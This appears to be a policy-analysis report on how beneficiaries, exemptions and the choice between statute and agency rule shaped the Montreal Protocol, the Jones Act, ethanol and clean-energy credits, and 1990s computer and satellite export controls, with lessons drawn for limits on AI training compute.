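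*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's pursuit of its economic interests helped shape the treaty. CFCs were becoming less profitable, while limits on them would give DuPont and a few other producers new, more profitable markets for substitutes. *Du Pont*, a campaigners' case study, accuses the chemical industry of making sure it could control the market for replacements before regulation arrived.

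DuPont attributes its 1988 commitment to phase out CFCs to the science. It says it acted voluntarily after evaluating an international panel's report on ozone trends, more than two years before governments agreed to a complete phase-out. This fits the timing of the phase-out, but it cannot explain why the industry had supported the treaty the year before.

Profit can't explain everything either, since DuPont had spent years asking regulators to wait. In a business-school case study, INSEAD (2026) describes nearly two decades of evasion and asks why the company did not act in the early 1970s. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's eventual change of position partly to the political effect of the ozone hole's discovery and the threat of regulation in the United States. An American ban would have cost DuPont sales while foreign companies went on selling CFCs, but a treaty would restrict its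 rivals as well. Most plausibly, science made some limit likely, and the prospect of selling substitutes then made an international limit attractive to DuPont.

The industry's first substitutes for CFCs included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage the ozone layer, though less. Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of big companies, reported that an industry group founded by DuPont and other makers and users of CFCs had told Congress that HCFCs could be used "well into the next century". Governments later agreed to phase out HCFCs too. If they had instead written HCFCs into the treaty as the required replacement, they would have repeated the mistake of the scrubber rule.

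### What the treaty achieved

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol. According to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, measured against their level before the ozone hole appeared. WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. Weather caused more ozone loss in 2026 than in 2025, but NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, says the long-term recovery is still on track.

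The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (ingredients for other chemicals), because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

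Many companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year. That October, governments agreed to add the Kigali Amendment to the treaty to limit HFCs too. Developed countries must cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% or 85% about a decade later.

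According to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs fell in 2024 after peaking in 2023. The Secretariat projects that the cuts will prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The 2024 fall is at least consistent with these forecasts.

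American makers of refrigerants and air conditioners supported both the Kigali Amendment and the US law implementing it, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020. DuPont had earlier promoted HFCs as safe and cost-effective, although its environmental manager, McFarland, acknowledged in *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)* that they contributed to climate change. Companies with newer refrigerants to sell had much the same reason to support a limit on HFCs as DuPont had to support one on CFCs. A single international schedule also let manufacturers plan their products years ahead.

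### Gaining from the goal or from the method

A beneficiary gains from a law's goal if it earns more whenever the harm falls, and from the law's method if it earns more only when people reduce the harm in a particular way. Eastern coal producers clearly gained from the method. If utilities reduced sulphur by buying western coal, the air improved but eastern mines lost customers.

DuPont's incentives were more mixed. Each cut in CFCs enlarged the market for replacements, so the company could earn more as the harm fell. But it would have gained nothing if everyone had returned to ammonia, and it had a reason to defend HCFCs as long as they sold well. Its interests did less damage because the treaty limited the harmful chemicals and left users to choose among the alternatives. DuPont had to compete for customers, and governments could restrict a substitute later if it proved harmful.

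An ally like DuPont can make a rule much stronger, because it can develop products that make tighter limits affordable and has a reason to want its competitors to comply. An ally like eastern coal may still help pass a rule that does some good, as the projected 14% fall in emissions suggests. But it will resist any change that reaches the goal in another way, even one that would make the rule stricter.

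Few companies gain directly from the safety that supporters of compute restrictions want. A testing laboratory, for example, earns money when the law requires tests, whether or not the tests prevent a catastrophe. The closest parallel to DuPont would be a developer that could sell a safer kind of AI system once a rule restricted the dangerous kind. That developer would be a valuable ally, but probably less valuable once another developer had an even safer system.

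### Reading a draft rule

An analyst can also test a draft bill by looking for an equivalent rule without the rent. This means removing the required method, keeping the target, and asking which supporters would leave. Eastern coal interests would have left the clean-air coalition at once. A bill that required one kind of chip-tracking device could attract support from its manufacturer, which might withdraw that support if exporters could use any equally effective method. The analyst should also read the committee report, in case supporters have added language there that they could not get into the bill.

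The next question is whether the draft rules out a cheaper way to reach the same target. The cost of removing a ton of sulphur varied four- to sixfold between coals, and a difference that large calls for a good reason to rule out the cheaper method. Enforcement may be one, since inspectors may find it easier to check a device than a promise to buy cleaner fuel. Supporters of the costlier method should be able to say what it makes easier to enforce. If the cheaper method would be just as easy to check, the rule more likely exists to benefit whoever sells the costlier one.

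Exemptions that depend on a forecast deserve particular suspicion. Congress exempted old boilers because it expected them to be retired soon, and treaty negotiators exempted feedstocks because they expected hardly any to leak. In both cases the exempt companies had little reason to make the forecast come true. A limit on data centres might exempt existing sites on the grounds that their chips will soon be obsolete, but the owners could replace the chips. Giving the exemption an end date, or capping the total computing power at each exempt site, would be safer.

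## What beneficiaries defend: shipping, ethanol and clean-energy credits

Politicians sometimes try to protect a policy by making sure somebody profits from it. When a factory depends on a tax credit, its owners, its workers and its member of Congress have a reason to defend the credit, whatever they thought of the original law. This has worked unevenly in the United States. The Jones Act of 1920 still protects American shipping, although the fleet it covers has been shrinking for decades. The ethanol mandate kept growing after environmental groups turned against it. The clean-energy credits of 2022 drew most of their investment to Republican districts, but Republicans cut them back within three years.

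### How a policy creates its own defenders

Political scientists call this effect policy feedback. Paul Pierson, in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), described two main ways a policy changes later politics. It gives people resources and incentives, such as an income to defend and the money to defend it, and it gives them information and cues that shape how they see politics. A monthly pension, for example, reminds pensioners that they share an interest. Pierson thought most research on policy feedback was anecdotal and had done little to explain when these effects occur.

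Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, a tremendous political success. They write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits. Some of Medicare's sponsors also hoped it would lead to coverage for other groups, but it did not. People may defend what they already receive without campaigning for more. This is a problem for safety supporters, who need a limit on training compute to become stricter every year.

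Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, followed reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields after they became law. The lasting ones destroyed the old network of interests around a policy and changed who had power over it. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, explains that these reforms were the hardest to achieve because they served the general public and had no powerful interest group behind them. Such a reform can last without defenders who profit from it if its old opponents have gone out of business or adapted.

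*How long do policy changes matter* found no sign that voters change their minds in response to a policy, or that policies build their own support over time. Feedback could still come through organised groups, because a shipbuilder will keep paying attention to a shipping law long after voters have forgotten it. This suggests that an analyst should look for feedback among people who earn their living from a policy.

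### A shipping law for wartime

The Jones Act requires ships carrying cargo between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and mostly American-crewed. Congress wanted a merchant fleet that could carry the country's trade and serve the armed forces in wartime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Shipping Under the Jones Act*, the act's sponsor, Senator Wesley Jones of Washington, also wanted Alaska-bound cargo to go through Seattle. Shippers had been sending it by rail to Vancouver and onwards in foreign ships.

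A minority of the House committee warned in 1919 that shipbuilders with a captive market would charge more. American ships cost about 20% more than foreign ones in 1922, twice as much by the 1950s and three times as much by the 1990s. *New Data Lay Bare the Jones Act's Broken Shipbuilding Bargain* (Grabow, 2026) cites an estimate of at least $240 million for a medium-sized American tanker, compared with $51 million abroad. Grabow works at the Cato Institute, which favours repealing the Jones Act, but the prices come from companies in the trade.

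The fleet of oceangoing ships that qualify under the Act fell from 434 in 1950 to 181 in 2000 and 92 in April 2026. Today's ships are much larger, but the fleet's total carrying capacity in 2018 was still lower than in 1950. The United States built 0.03% of the world's commercial shipping by tonnage in 2025.

Shipping companies defend the Act even though it makes them pay much more for ships. Matson, which serves Hawaii, is paying more than $335 million each for three container ships that would cost at most $75 million each overseas. If Congress let foreign-built ships into the trade, a rival could enter it with three similar ships for at least $780 million less. Ordering the ships therefore gave Matson more reason to defend the Act. A 1935 amendment protects carriers further by permanently barring ships from domestic trade once their owners have sold them abroad or put them under a foreign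 flag.

Customers have few alternatives, because the fleet mostly serves Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. According to EconoFact, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2012 that shipping a container from the mainland cost $3,063 to Puerto Rico and $1,503 to the neighbouring Dominican Republic. Puerto Ricans can't do much about this in Congress, where they have no voting member.

### Does it still provide ships for a war?

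The Jones Act's defenders can point to real military benefits. The Maritime Administration's *United States-Flag Privately-Owned Merchant Fleet Report* (2026) classes 74 of the 92 Jones Act ships as militarily useful, including 44 of the 63 useful tankers under the American flag. But all 96 American-flagged ships outside the Jones Act fleet are militarily useful too, and the law doesn't require their owners to buy American-built ships. Those 96 include 24 ships designed to carry vehicles, compared with nine in the Jones Act fleet.

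The need for crews is a better argument for the Jones Act than the need for ships. The armed forces keep a reserve of government-owned cargo ships with skeleton crews and rely on merchant sailors to operate them in a crisis. Officials estimated in 2017 that they would need 11,678 sailors to run the reserve and the commercial fleet together. Jones Act ships employed about 3,380. The total pool of sailors was large enough for a six-month operation but about 1,800 short for a longer one.

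The reserve ships are mostly foreign-built. According to FreightWaves' *Pentagon wants to buy 10 cargo ships to bolster aging logistics fleet*, the median age of the 46 reserve ships that carry vehicles was 47 years. The military found the American shipyards the Act protects too expensive, and has begun replacing these ships with used ones from the commercial market. The Navy estimated that a new American-built ship would cost 26 times as much as a used foreign one.

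The Gulf War of 1990–91 tested the system. In October 1990 Warren Leback, the head of the Maritime Administration, said that without foreign-flagged ships, gathering enough vessels for the troops already in the region would have taken until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf Crisis Exposed U.S. Deployment Flaws, Official Says*. The Cato Institute's *Rust Buckets* reports that American officials twice asked to use Soviet cargo ships, and Moscow refused.

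Defenders reply that the country would have even fewer ships, sailors and shipyards without the Act. *Staying Afloat* (2024) argues that China's lead over the United States is greater in commercial shipping than in any other strategically important industry. The Lexington Institute (2026) treats the small size of the American-flagged fleet as a reason to rebuild it. Shipbuilders point out that the Act supports their yards at no direct cost to the government. Defenders are right that the fleet's decline doesn't prove the law caused it, since railways and pipelines also took much of the coastal trade.

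The defenders' argument justifies some support for shipping, but other kinds might achieve more. The Maritime Security Program pays about $5 million a year for each of 60 ships that the military can call on, roughly $300 million in total, and the owners may buy these ships abroad. The Congressional Research Service describes another option, in which the government would order its own reserve ships from American yards and let coastal carriers buy cheaper foreign ones. Taxpayers would pay for the shipyards, and lower freight rates might win cargo back from the railways and create more jobs for sailors. The yards could benefit, but carriers with expensive American ships would lose their protection.

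Shipyards have also weakened the requirement to build in America. The Coast Guard lets them import engines and some other parts, and the two yards that build large commercial ships have used South Korean designs. Shipyard unions sued in 2007 to stop yards from building such "kit ships", and lost. The yards argued, probably correctly, that a stricter rule would raise prices and reduce orders. But a yard that depends on Korean engines and engineering is less useful in a war that interrupts trade with Asia.

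### The longest waiver

In March 2026 the war with Iran disrupted oil supplies, and the Trump administration let foreign ships carry fuel and other goods between American ports for 60 days. The law allows such waivers only in the interest of national defence, so the government suspended the Act on the same grounds used to justify it.

Unions, carriers and shipbuilders all objected to the Jones Act waiver. Schuler's *Maritime Labor Coalition Renews Call to End Jones Act Waiver* (2026) lists seven organisations that wanted it to end, including the country's largest federation of transport unions. Speaker Mike Johnson and 51 other House Republicans asked President Trump to let it expire in August, according to Reuters' *House Republican Leaders Urge Trump to Let Jones Act Waivers Expire* (2026). Democrats defended the Act too. Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the waiver was creating uncertainty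 just as Congress was trying to expand shipbuilding, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Blasts Trump's Suspension of the Jones Act*.

Trump extended the waiver but made it much narrower. Companies now have to apply for each voyage, and officials check whether an American ship is available. The government granted about 300 waivers under the looser rules of March and May, but only about 48 between August and mid-November, according to MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026). The rate fell from roughly 60 a month to 16. On 16 November the administration extended the waiver again, until 14 February 2027.

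The industry was strong enough to restrict the waiver but not to end it. *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days* (Schuler, 2026) reports a complaint from Aaron Smith, who leads a group of offshore shipping companies, that investors learn from each extension that their market can disappear "on the whim of a bureaucrat". Investors who believe this will order fewer ships, so the waiver could leave the Act with weaker defenders in the future even though its text hasn't changed. Analysts found that the waiver had little effect on petrol prices, so drivers had little reason to fight for it.

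Congress still shows no sign of giving up on the industry. In October a bipartisan group of 119 lawmakers asked for more shipbuilding support in the annual defence law, according to *More Than 100 Lawmakers Push to Include SHIPS for America Act* (Schuler, 2026). Lawmakers can cite a weak fleet as a reason for more help as easily as for less. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has recommended that the Maritime Administration set measurable goals for its existing shipbuilding aid, and without such goals nobody can show that the aid has failed.

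### Ethanol without the environmentalists

In 2005 Congress began requiring fuel companies to blend plant-based fuels, mostly ethanol from corn, into petrol. Farmers and ethanol producers wanted a market for their products, advocates of energy security wanted the country to import less oil, and some environmentalists hoped for lower greenhouse gas emissions. In 2007 Congress raised the target to 36 billion gallons a year by 2022. Up to 15 billion gallons could come from corn ethanol, and 16 billion were meant to come from grasses, wood and farm waste.

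The Natural Resources Defense Council had promoted fuels from grasses and waste in a 2004 report, but by 2010 it was campaigning to end the tax credit for corn ethanol. That year, former vice president Al Gore admitted that he had supported corn ethanol partly to please Iowa farmers before running for president. The Sierra Club later went to court over the 2018 fuel quotas, and the National Wildlife Federation backed a bill to phase out the corn requirement. Their disappointment is understandable, because the industry never learned to make the cleaner fuels from grasses and waste cheaply. For 2022, the EPA required only 0.63 billion gallons of them instead of 16 billion.

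In *Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), Tyler Lark and colleagues compared what happened between 2008 and 2016 with a model of what would have happened without the mandate's 2007 expansion. They estimated that the expansion raised corn prices by 30% and led farmers to plant corn on 8.7% more land. Ploughing land releases carbon from the soil, and corn needs fertiliser that releases nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas. They concluded that the ethanol produced under the mandate was no better for the climate than petrol, and probably at least 24% worse.

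Farzad Taheripour of Purdue University, Michael Wang of Argonne National Laboratory and colleagues disputed this. They argued that Lark's team had overstated how much carbon the soil lost, partly by treating former cropland as long-established grassland. They also thought the team had double-counted some fertiliser emissions. Lark's team rejected the criticisms. An earlier study for the US Department of Agriculture had put ethanol's emissions 39% below those of petrol.

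Most of the disagreement is about the mandate's effect on land use, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe what farmers would have planted without it. Lark's figure is therefore far from certain. But the 2007 law required new ethanol plants to cut emissions by at least 20% compared with petrol, and exempted plants already operating or under construction. Most corn ethanol came from exempt plants, so the industry could meet the mandate without showing any climate benefit. Congress had made a similar exception for old coal boilers.

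Environmental groups left the coalition, but farmers and ethanol producers did not need them. Ethanol takes more than a third of the American corn crop and has supporters in both parties across the Midwest. The EPA raised the total renewable fuel requirement from 20.94 billion gallons in 2023 to 22.33 billion in 2025, and in June 2025 it proposed 24.02 billion for 2026. Corn ethanol's share stayed at about 15 billion gallons, so most of the recent growth came from other fuels, including diesel made from soybean oil. This gave soybean farmers a reason to defend the mandate too.

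Oil refiners were rich and organised, but they could not get the mandate repealed. They did win exemptions for dozens of small refineries during Trump's first term.

### The clean-energy credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars, batteries, hydrogen and the factories that make clean-energy equipment. No Republican voted for it. Its supporters hoped new factories would win over the districts that got them, and the law paid extra for projects in areas that had depended on fossil fuels. E2, a business group that tracks investment announcements, found that Republican districts received about four fifths of the money. Companies had other reasons to choose these districts, including cheap land and earlier plans for car factories in the South.

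Some Republicans defended the clean-energy credits. In August 2024, Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York led a letter from 18 House Republicans warning against repealing credits that companies had relied on when they began building. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a similar letter. Republican senators Lisa Murkowski, Thom Tillis, John Curtis and Jerry Moran followed in April.

In July 2025 Congress passed a huge bill that cut the credits, extended Trump's earlier tax cuts and reduced spending on health insurance for poor people. The Senate passed it first, 51 to 50. Tillis voted against it, mainly because of the health cuts, while the other three senators voted for it. The House then passed it 218 to 214. Only two Republicans opposed it, so nearly all the House members who had asked to protect the credits voted to cut them.

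The cuts were very uneven:

| Credit | What happened in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended for cars bought after September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and insulation | Ended after 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or operate by the end of 2027 |
| Hydrogen | Projects must start construction before 2028, five years earlier than before |
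| Factory output, including batteries and solar parts | Mostly kept; wind parts lose it after 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and grid batteries | Full credit for projects that start construction by the end of 2033 |
| Carbon capture | Kept, with a higher rate when companies use the carbon dioxide to extract oil |
| Clean fuels, including some ethanol | Extended by two years, to the end of 2029 |

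The letters may have had some effect. The House's first version would have given wind and solar projects only 60 days to start construction, but the final law gave them a year. Murkowski helped negotiate that change and the removal of a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects. These concessions helped companies with projects nearly ready to build but did little for projects planned for the 2030s.

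### Why the results differed

The factory credits survived much better than the car credits, partly because their gains were more concentrated. A car buyer who received $7,500 had little reason to organise once the money was spent, while a battery manufacturer could expect payments every year. Large, well-organised companies also build wind farms, but they lost badly. Trump had opposed wind power for years, which made it harder for Republicans to defend.

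The age of the credits mattered too. Many of the promised factories did not exist yet, and people who might one day work in a factory are harder to organise than people who already do. Laws are also most likely to be repealed in their first ten years. But the production credit for wind was not spared, even though it dated from 1992.

Party loyalty probably mattered more. The Jones Act and the ethanol mandate have defenders in both parties, while Republicans associated the credits with President Biden. Republicans also had to accept or reject a whole bill that contained tax cuts they wanted. They may still have valued the factories, but their votes show that members can put their party's main priorities ahead of a local benefit when they have to choose. Signing a letter is easier because it doesn't force that choice.

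The cost to the budget also mattered. Congress's forecasters first expected the energy credits to cost about $270 billion over ten years, but later estimates were two or three times higher. Cutting them saved roughly half a trillion dollars, which helped pay for the tax cuts. Repealing the Jones Act, by contrast, would save the Treasury very little, because customers pay for the law through higher freight rates.

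Ethanol provides the best comparison, because Congress supported it with a tax credit as well as the mandate. The credit cost about $6 billion a year, and Congress let it expire at the end of 2011 but kept the mandate. Both policies supported the same fuel and benefited the same groups, so this is good evidence that a policy is more likely to last when its cost is hidden in consumer prices than when it appears in the budget. The comparison isn't perfect, because the mandate already guaranteed sales, so producers had less need to fight for the credit.

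Research by Stuart Kasdin, described by the Niskanen Center, found that using the tax code can help programmes survive. The clean-energy credits are an important exception. A tax credit usually avoids the yearly fight for funding, but it becomes a tempting target when the majority party needs money for something else.

For compute, this suggests that a limit paid for through higher prices would be safer from budget cuts than a subsidy for safe data centres. It would still need supporters in both parties. Beneficiaries in the right districts may win a delay or an exemption, but safety supporters shouldn't count on them to overcome opposition from a president of their own party.

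### When the payment outlives the purpose

The clean-fuel credit is the clearest example of a payment that survived while its purpose weakened. It pays producers more for fuels with lower emissions, so their payment depends on how emissions are counted. When Congress extended the credit in 2025, it told officials to ignore emissions from indirect land-use change, which occurs when farmers elsewhere clear land to replace crops used for fuel. The new rule made it easier for corn ethanol to qualify without making the fuel any cleaner.

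The carbon capture credit had a similar result. The 2022 law paid companies more to store carbon dioxide permanently than to use it for extracting oil. The 2025 law raised the rate for oil extraction to match the rate for permanent storage. This gave oil companies a stronger reason to defend the credit, but climate campaigners lost the advantage it had given to permanent storage.

Someone who counted only which credits survived would see these changes as successes. Whether they count as failures depends on the purpose they are judged by. The ethanol mandate has served corn farmers well even if Lark's team is right about emissions. The Jones Act still protects seafaring jobs and a few shipyards, although it provides only part of the sealift Congress wanted.

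Safety supporters could face the same problem with a rule requiring safety tests before a large training run. Testing laboratories would defend the rule, and AI companies might accept it if the tests became easy to pass.

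## Agency rule or statute: earlier controls on computers and satellites

Policymakers can protect a restriction by finding someone who profits from it, or by writing it into a statute, which officials can't loosen without going back to Congress. In the 1990s the United States used both agency rules and a statute to keep advanced technology from China and other countries. The rules limited exports of fast computers, but the president could change them, and the limit rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years. Satellite exports were restricted by a statute that only Congress could change, and Congress took almost 14 years to reverse it.

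### Measuring a fast computer

The computer rules relied on one number, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which estimates how fast a computer could work in principle. GAO noted in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher figure meant more raw speed but did not measure how well a machine would do any particular job.

From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licence, while Iran, Iraq and the other states in tier 4 could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above the limit to these countries, and until 2000 the limit was lower for military buyers.

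The first two rows of the table give the government's general definition of a supercomputer, and the others give the limits for tier 3. The figures come from 1997 testimony by the Bureau of Export Administration (BIS's name until 2002), from BIS's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*, and from GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Took effect |
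|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | 1992 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | February 1994 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | January 1996 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Civilian at once; military in January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Civilian at once; military in August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | October 2000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | January 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

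The limits did not change in 1997 or 1998. They then rose five times in two and a half years.

### Why the limits rose

Officials argued that ordinary computers kept overtaking the limits. In late 1997 the Bureau of Export Administration told Congress that a chip the size of a dime could already perform 1,300 MTOPS, and that a limit of 2,000 might soon apply to video games. "We cannot control the uncontrollable," its witness said. By October 1999, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), single chips from Motorola and AMD did exceed 2,000 MTOPS, and a computer with eight Intel processors exceeded the civilian limit of 7,000.

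Faster chips justified some increase in the limit, but they don't explain the size of the later increases. The civilian limit of July 1999 roughly matched a computer with eight of Intel's next Pentium chips, each rated at 1,750 MTOPS. The limit of January 2002 matched one with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, each rated at 6,500. The chips were a little under four times as fast, but the limit rose 15-fold. If officials had kept to eight processors, the new limit would have been about 45,000 MTOPS instead of 190,000. The rest of the increase came from assuming that computers with 32 processors would soon be common.

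That assumption was wrong. The president's report to Congress had named ten companies as suppliers of such computers in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making any by May. Others told GAO there was little software or demand for such powerful machines.

The forecast had come from the industry. A letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, prompted the 2002 increase. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that 32-processor computers would flood the market and that China was the market that mattered in the long run. Commerce Department officials said they made no formal study of foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, testified for GAO that the government had also relaxed earlier limits based on what manufacturers expected to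 mass-produce next, without waiting for actual sales.

Lobbying had also helped bring about the first increase. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes a vigorous campaign by electronics and computer companies during the 1992 election and President Clinton's first year in office. Clinton, who had significant support from Californian technology firms, first proposed a definition of 2,000 MTOPS. Japan, the other main producer, protested and would accept no more than 1,500.

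The evidence that foreign suppliers were taking sales from American firms was much weaker. In 1998 American exporters told GAO that they had lost no sales in tier 3 to foreign rivals. Japan and Germany had similar controls. The Commerce Department replied that GAO's question was too narrow, because computers and their parts now moved freely around the world. The objection had some merit, because a buyer in China could assemble a powerful computer from American chips that needed no licence. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency observed that the United States was helping to create the foreign supply by exporting the parts. When an industry argues that a product is "available abroad", it therefore matters who supplies it.

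Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of uncontrolled machines had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000, and called the controls ineffective. But clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match a single large machine. The limit probably still made some military work slower and more expensive.

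How much the increases harmed security is uncertain. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs, so by 2002 the limit let through nearly everything a foreign military might want. The Commerce Department thought that computer speed rarely held back a weapons programme. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, note that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. But an Energy Department study in 2001 found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had based the 2002 limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on the computers' military uses.

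### A law that asked for reasons

In 1997, American computers turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military research institute. Johnston explains that these discoveries put the industry on the defensive, and supporters of tighter controls got new requirements into the defence law that Congress passed that November. The Clinton administration opposed the new requirements.

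Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the law as later amended. The law made exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling a tier 3 country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could change the 2,000 figure, but first had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect American security.

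The law did little to slow the increases. The waiting period applied to raising the notice threshold, so the president could still raise the civilian licence limit at once. In July 1999 the civilian limit rose to 12,300 MTOPS, while exporters still had to give notice of sales above 2,000 until January. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. The limits rose twice in the four years before the law and four times in the four years after it. The law may have contributed to the lack of increases before July 1999, but so may the satellite scandal that broke in 1998.

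GAO found that the president's July 1999 report discussed the economic importance of the computer industry where it should have assessed the effect on national security. The two reports from 2000 were inadequate in several ways, and the one for the 2002 increase properly addressed none of the three questions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the next report still did not fully meet the law's requirements. These flaws did not stop any increase, because the law made the president wait after submitting a report but did not make the increase depend on the report's quality.

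Congress had also ordered the Commerce Department to check where exported computers ended up. By January 2002 about 700 checks were overdue, and an official testified that the Chinese government decided when inspectors could make them. The location checks in the Chip Security Act are partly meant to avoid this problem.

The 1997 law stopped presidents from abolishing the controls. Clinton supported ending them in January 2001 but had to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements. The requirements were still in force in June 2017, when President Trump delegated the required reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

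By then the controls were still in force, but for years they had affected very little trade, and few exporters still needed a licence. In fiscal 2001 the government approved 32 licences for computers worth $96.9 million, according to the Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2002). In fiscal 2005 the department approved 13, worth nearly $4.4 million, and refused no computer sales to tier 3 countries.

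The law also made it harder to fix the measure itself. By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was out of date, but Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require a change in the law. President Bush replaced it without one in 2006, using his power under the 1997 law to set a new level in a different unit, weighted teraflops. The statute had apparently been more flexible than Evans thought, and the delay had been at least partly a choice.

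### Satellites and Chinese rockets

Until 1992 the State Department licensed all satellite exports as munitions. Over the next four years the government moved licensing of commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department, which was more sympathetic to exporters. Because Chinese rockets were cheap, American companies often launched their satellites on them, and some of the rockets failed.

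After launch failures in 1995 and 1996, two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly gave China advice that it could use to make its ballistic missiles more accurate and reliable. At least three classified studies reportedly found that this had harmed national security, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Press reports also alleged that President Clinton had undermined the investigation in February 1998 by letting Loral provide similar help for another launch. To settle with the government, Loral eventually agreed to a fine of $20 million, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to one of $32 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

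Congress responded in the defence law for fiscal 1999 (Public Law 105-261), which Clinton signed in October 1998. The law moved "all satellites and related items" from the Commerce Department's list to the munitions list and removed the president's power to move them back. The change took effect on 15 March 1999, before the House committee investigating the allegations published its findings in May.

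The law was much broader than the scandal that produced it, which was about engineers helping China with rockets. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the satellite industry came to hate, exporters now needed a State Department arms licence even to sell a satellite part to France.

### Who took the lost sales

American satellite makers lost a large share of the world market. Researchers at the think tank CSIS found that their share fell from 83% before the change to 50% afterwards, according to Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006). The Satellite Industry Association, which counted differently, found a fall from 61% in 2000 to 41% in 2005, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008).

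In a 2001 study, the association and a research firm blamed the export rules for the decline. The State Department attributed part of it to stronger foreign competitors and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Via Satellite (2000) reported that world revenue from making satellites also fell, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. That explains lower sales, but not why American firms lost ground to foreign competitors.

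Buyers' choices are the best evidence that the controls mattered. According to The Space Review, after the change Chinese operators chose no satellites subject to American export rules and bought European ones instead. American firms also told CSIS that some foreign governments set deadlines that nobody waiting for an ITAR licence could meet. The French firm Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

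The controls therefore probably caused a good part of the decline, but the industry's estimate looks too high. The Aerospace Industries Association calculated that the controls cost satellite makers $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. That is about $2 billion a year, or a fifth of the world's satellite-making revenue in 1999. American makers lost roughly a fifth of the market between 2000 and 2005, by their own association's count, so the estimate implies that the controls caused almost all of that loss.

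### Satellites without American parts

Alcatel's satellite business developed a range of satellites without American components so that it could launch them on Chinese rockets without needing US approval. In July 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one of these, Chinasat 6B. It was the fourth satellite that the company, by then called Thales Alenia Space, had built for Chinese operators, according to *China Launches New Communications Satellite*, and no other Western company then offered such a range.

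The controls also hurt makers of small components. An executive named Fleeter told Via Satellite in 2008 that without the controls, "nobody would have developed their own star tracker", a device satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* also found that European aerospace companies were choosing to avoid American export controls.

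The law still achieved part of its purpose by keeping American satellite engineers away from Chinese launches, the subject of the scandal. But China kept buying advanced Western satellites and launching them on its own rockets, and the United States now had less influence over both the sales and the launches.

### How a law with no domestic winner lasted

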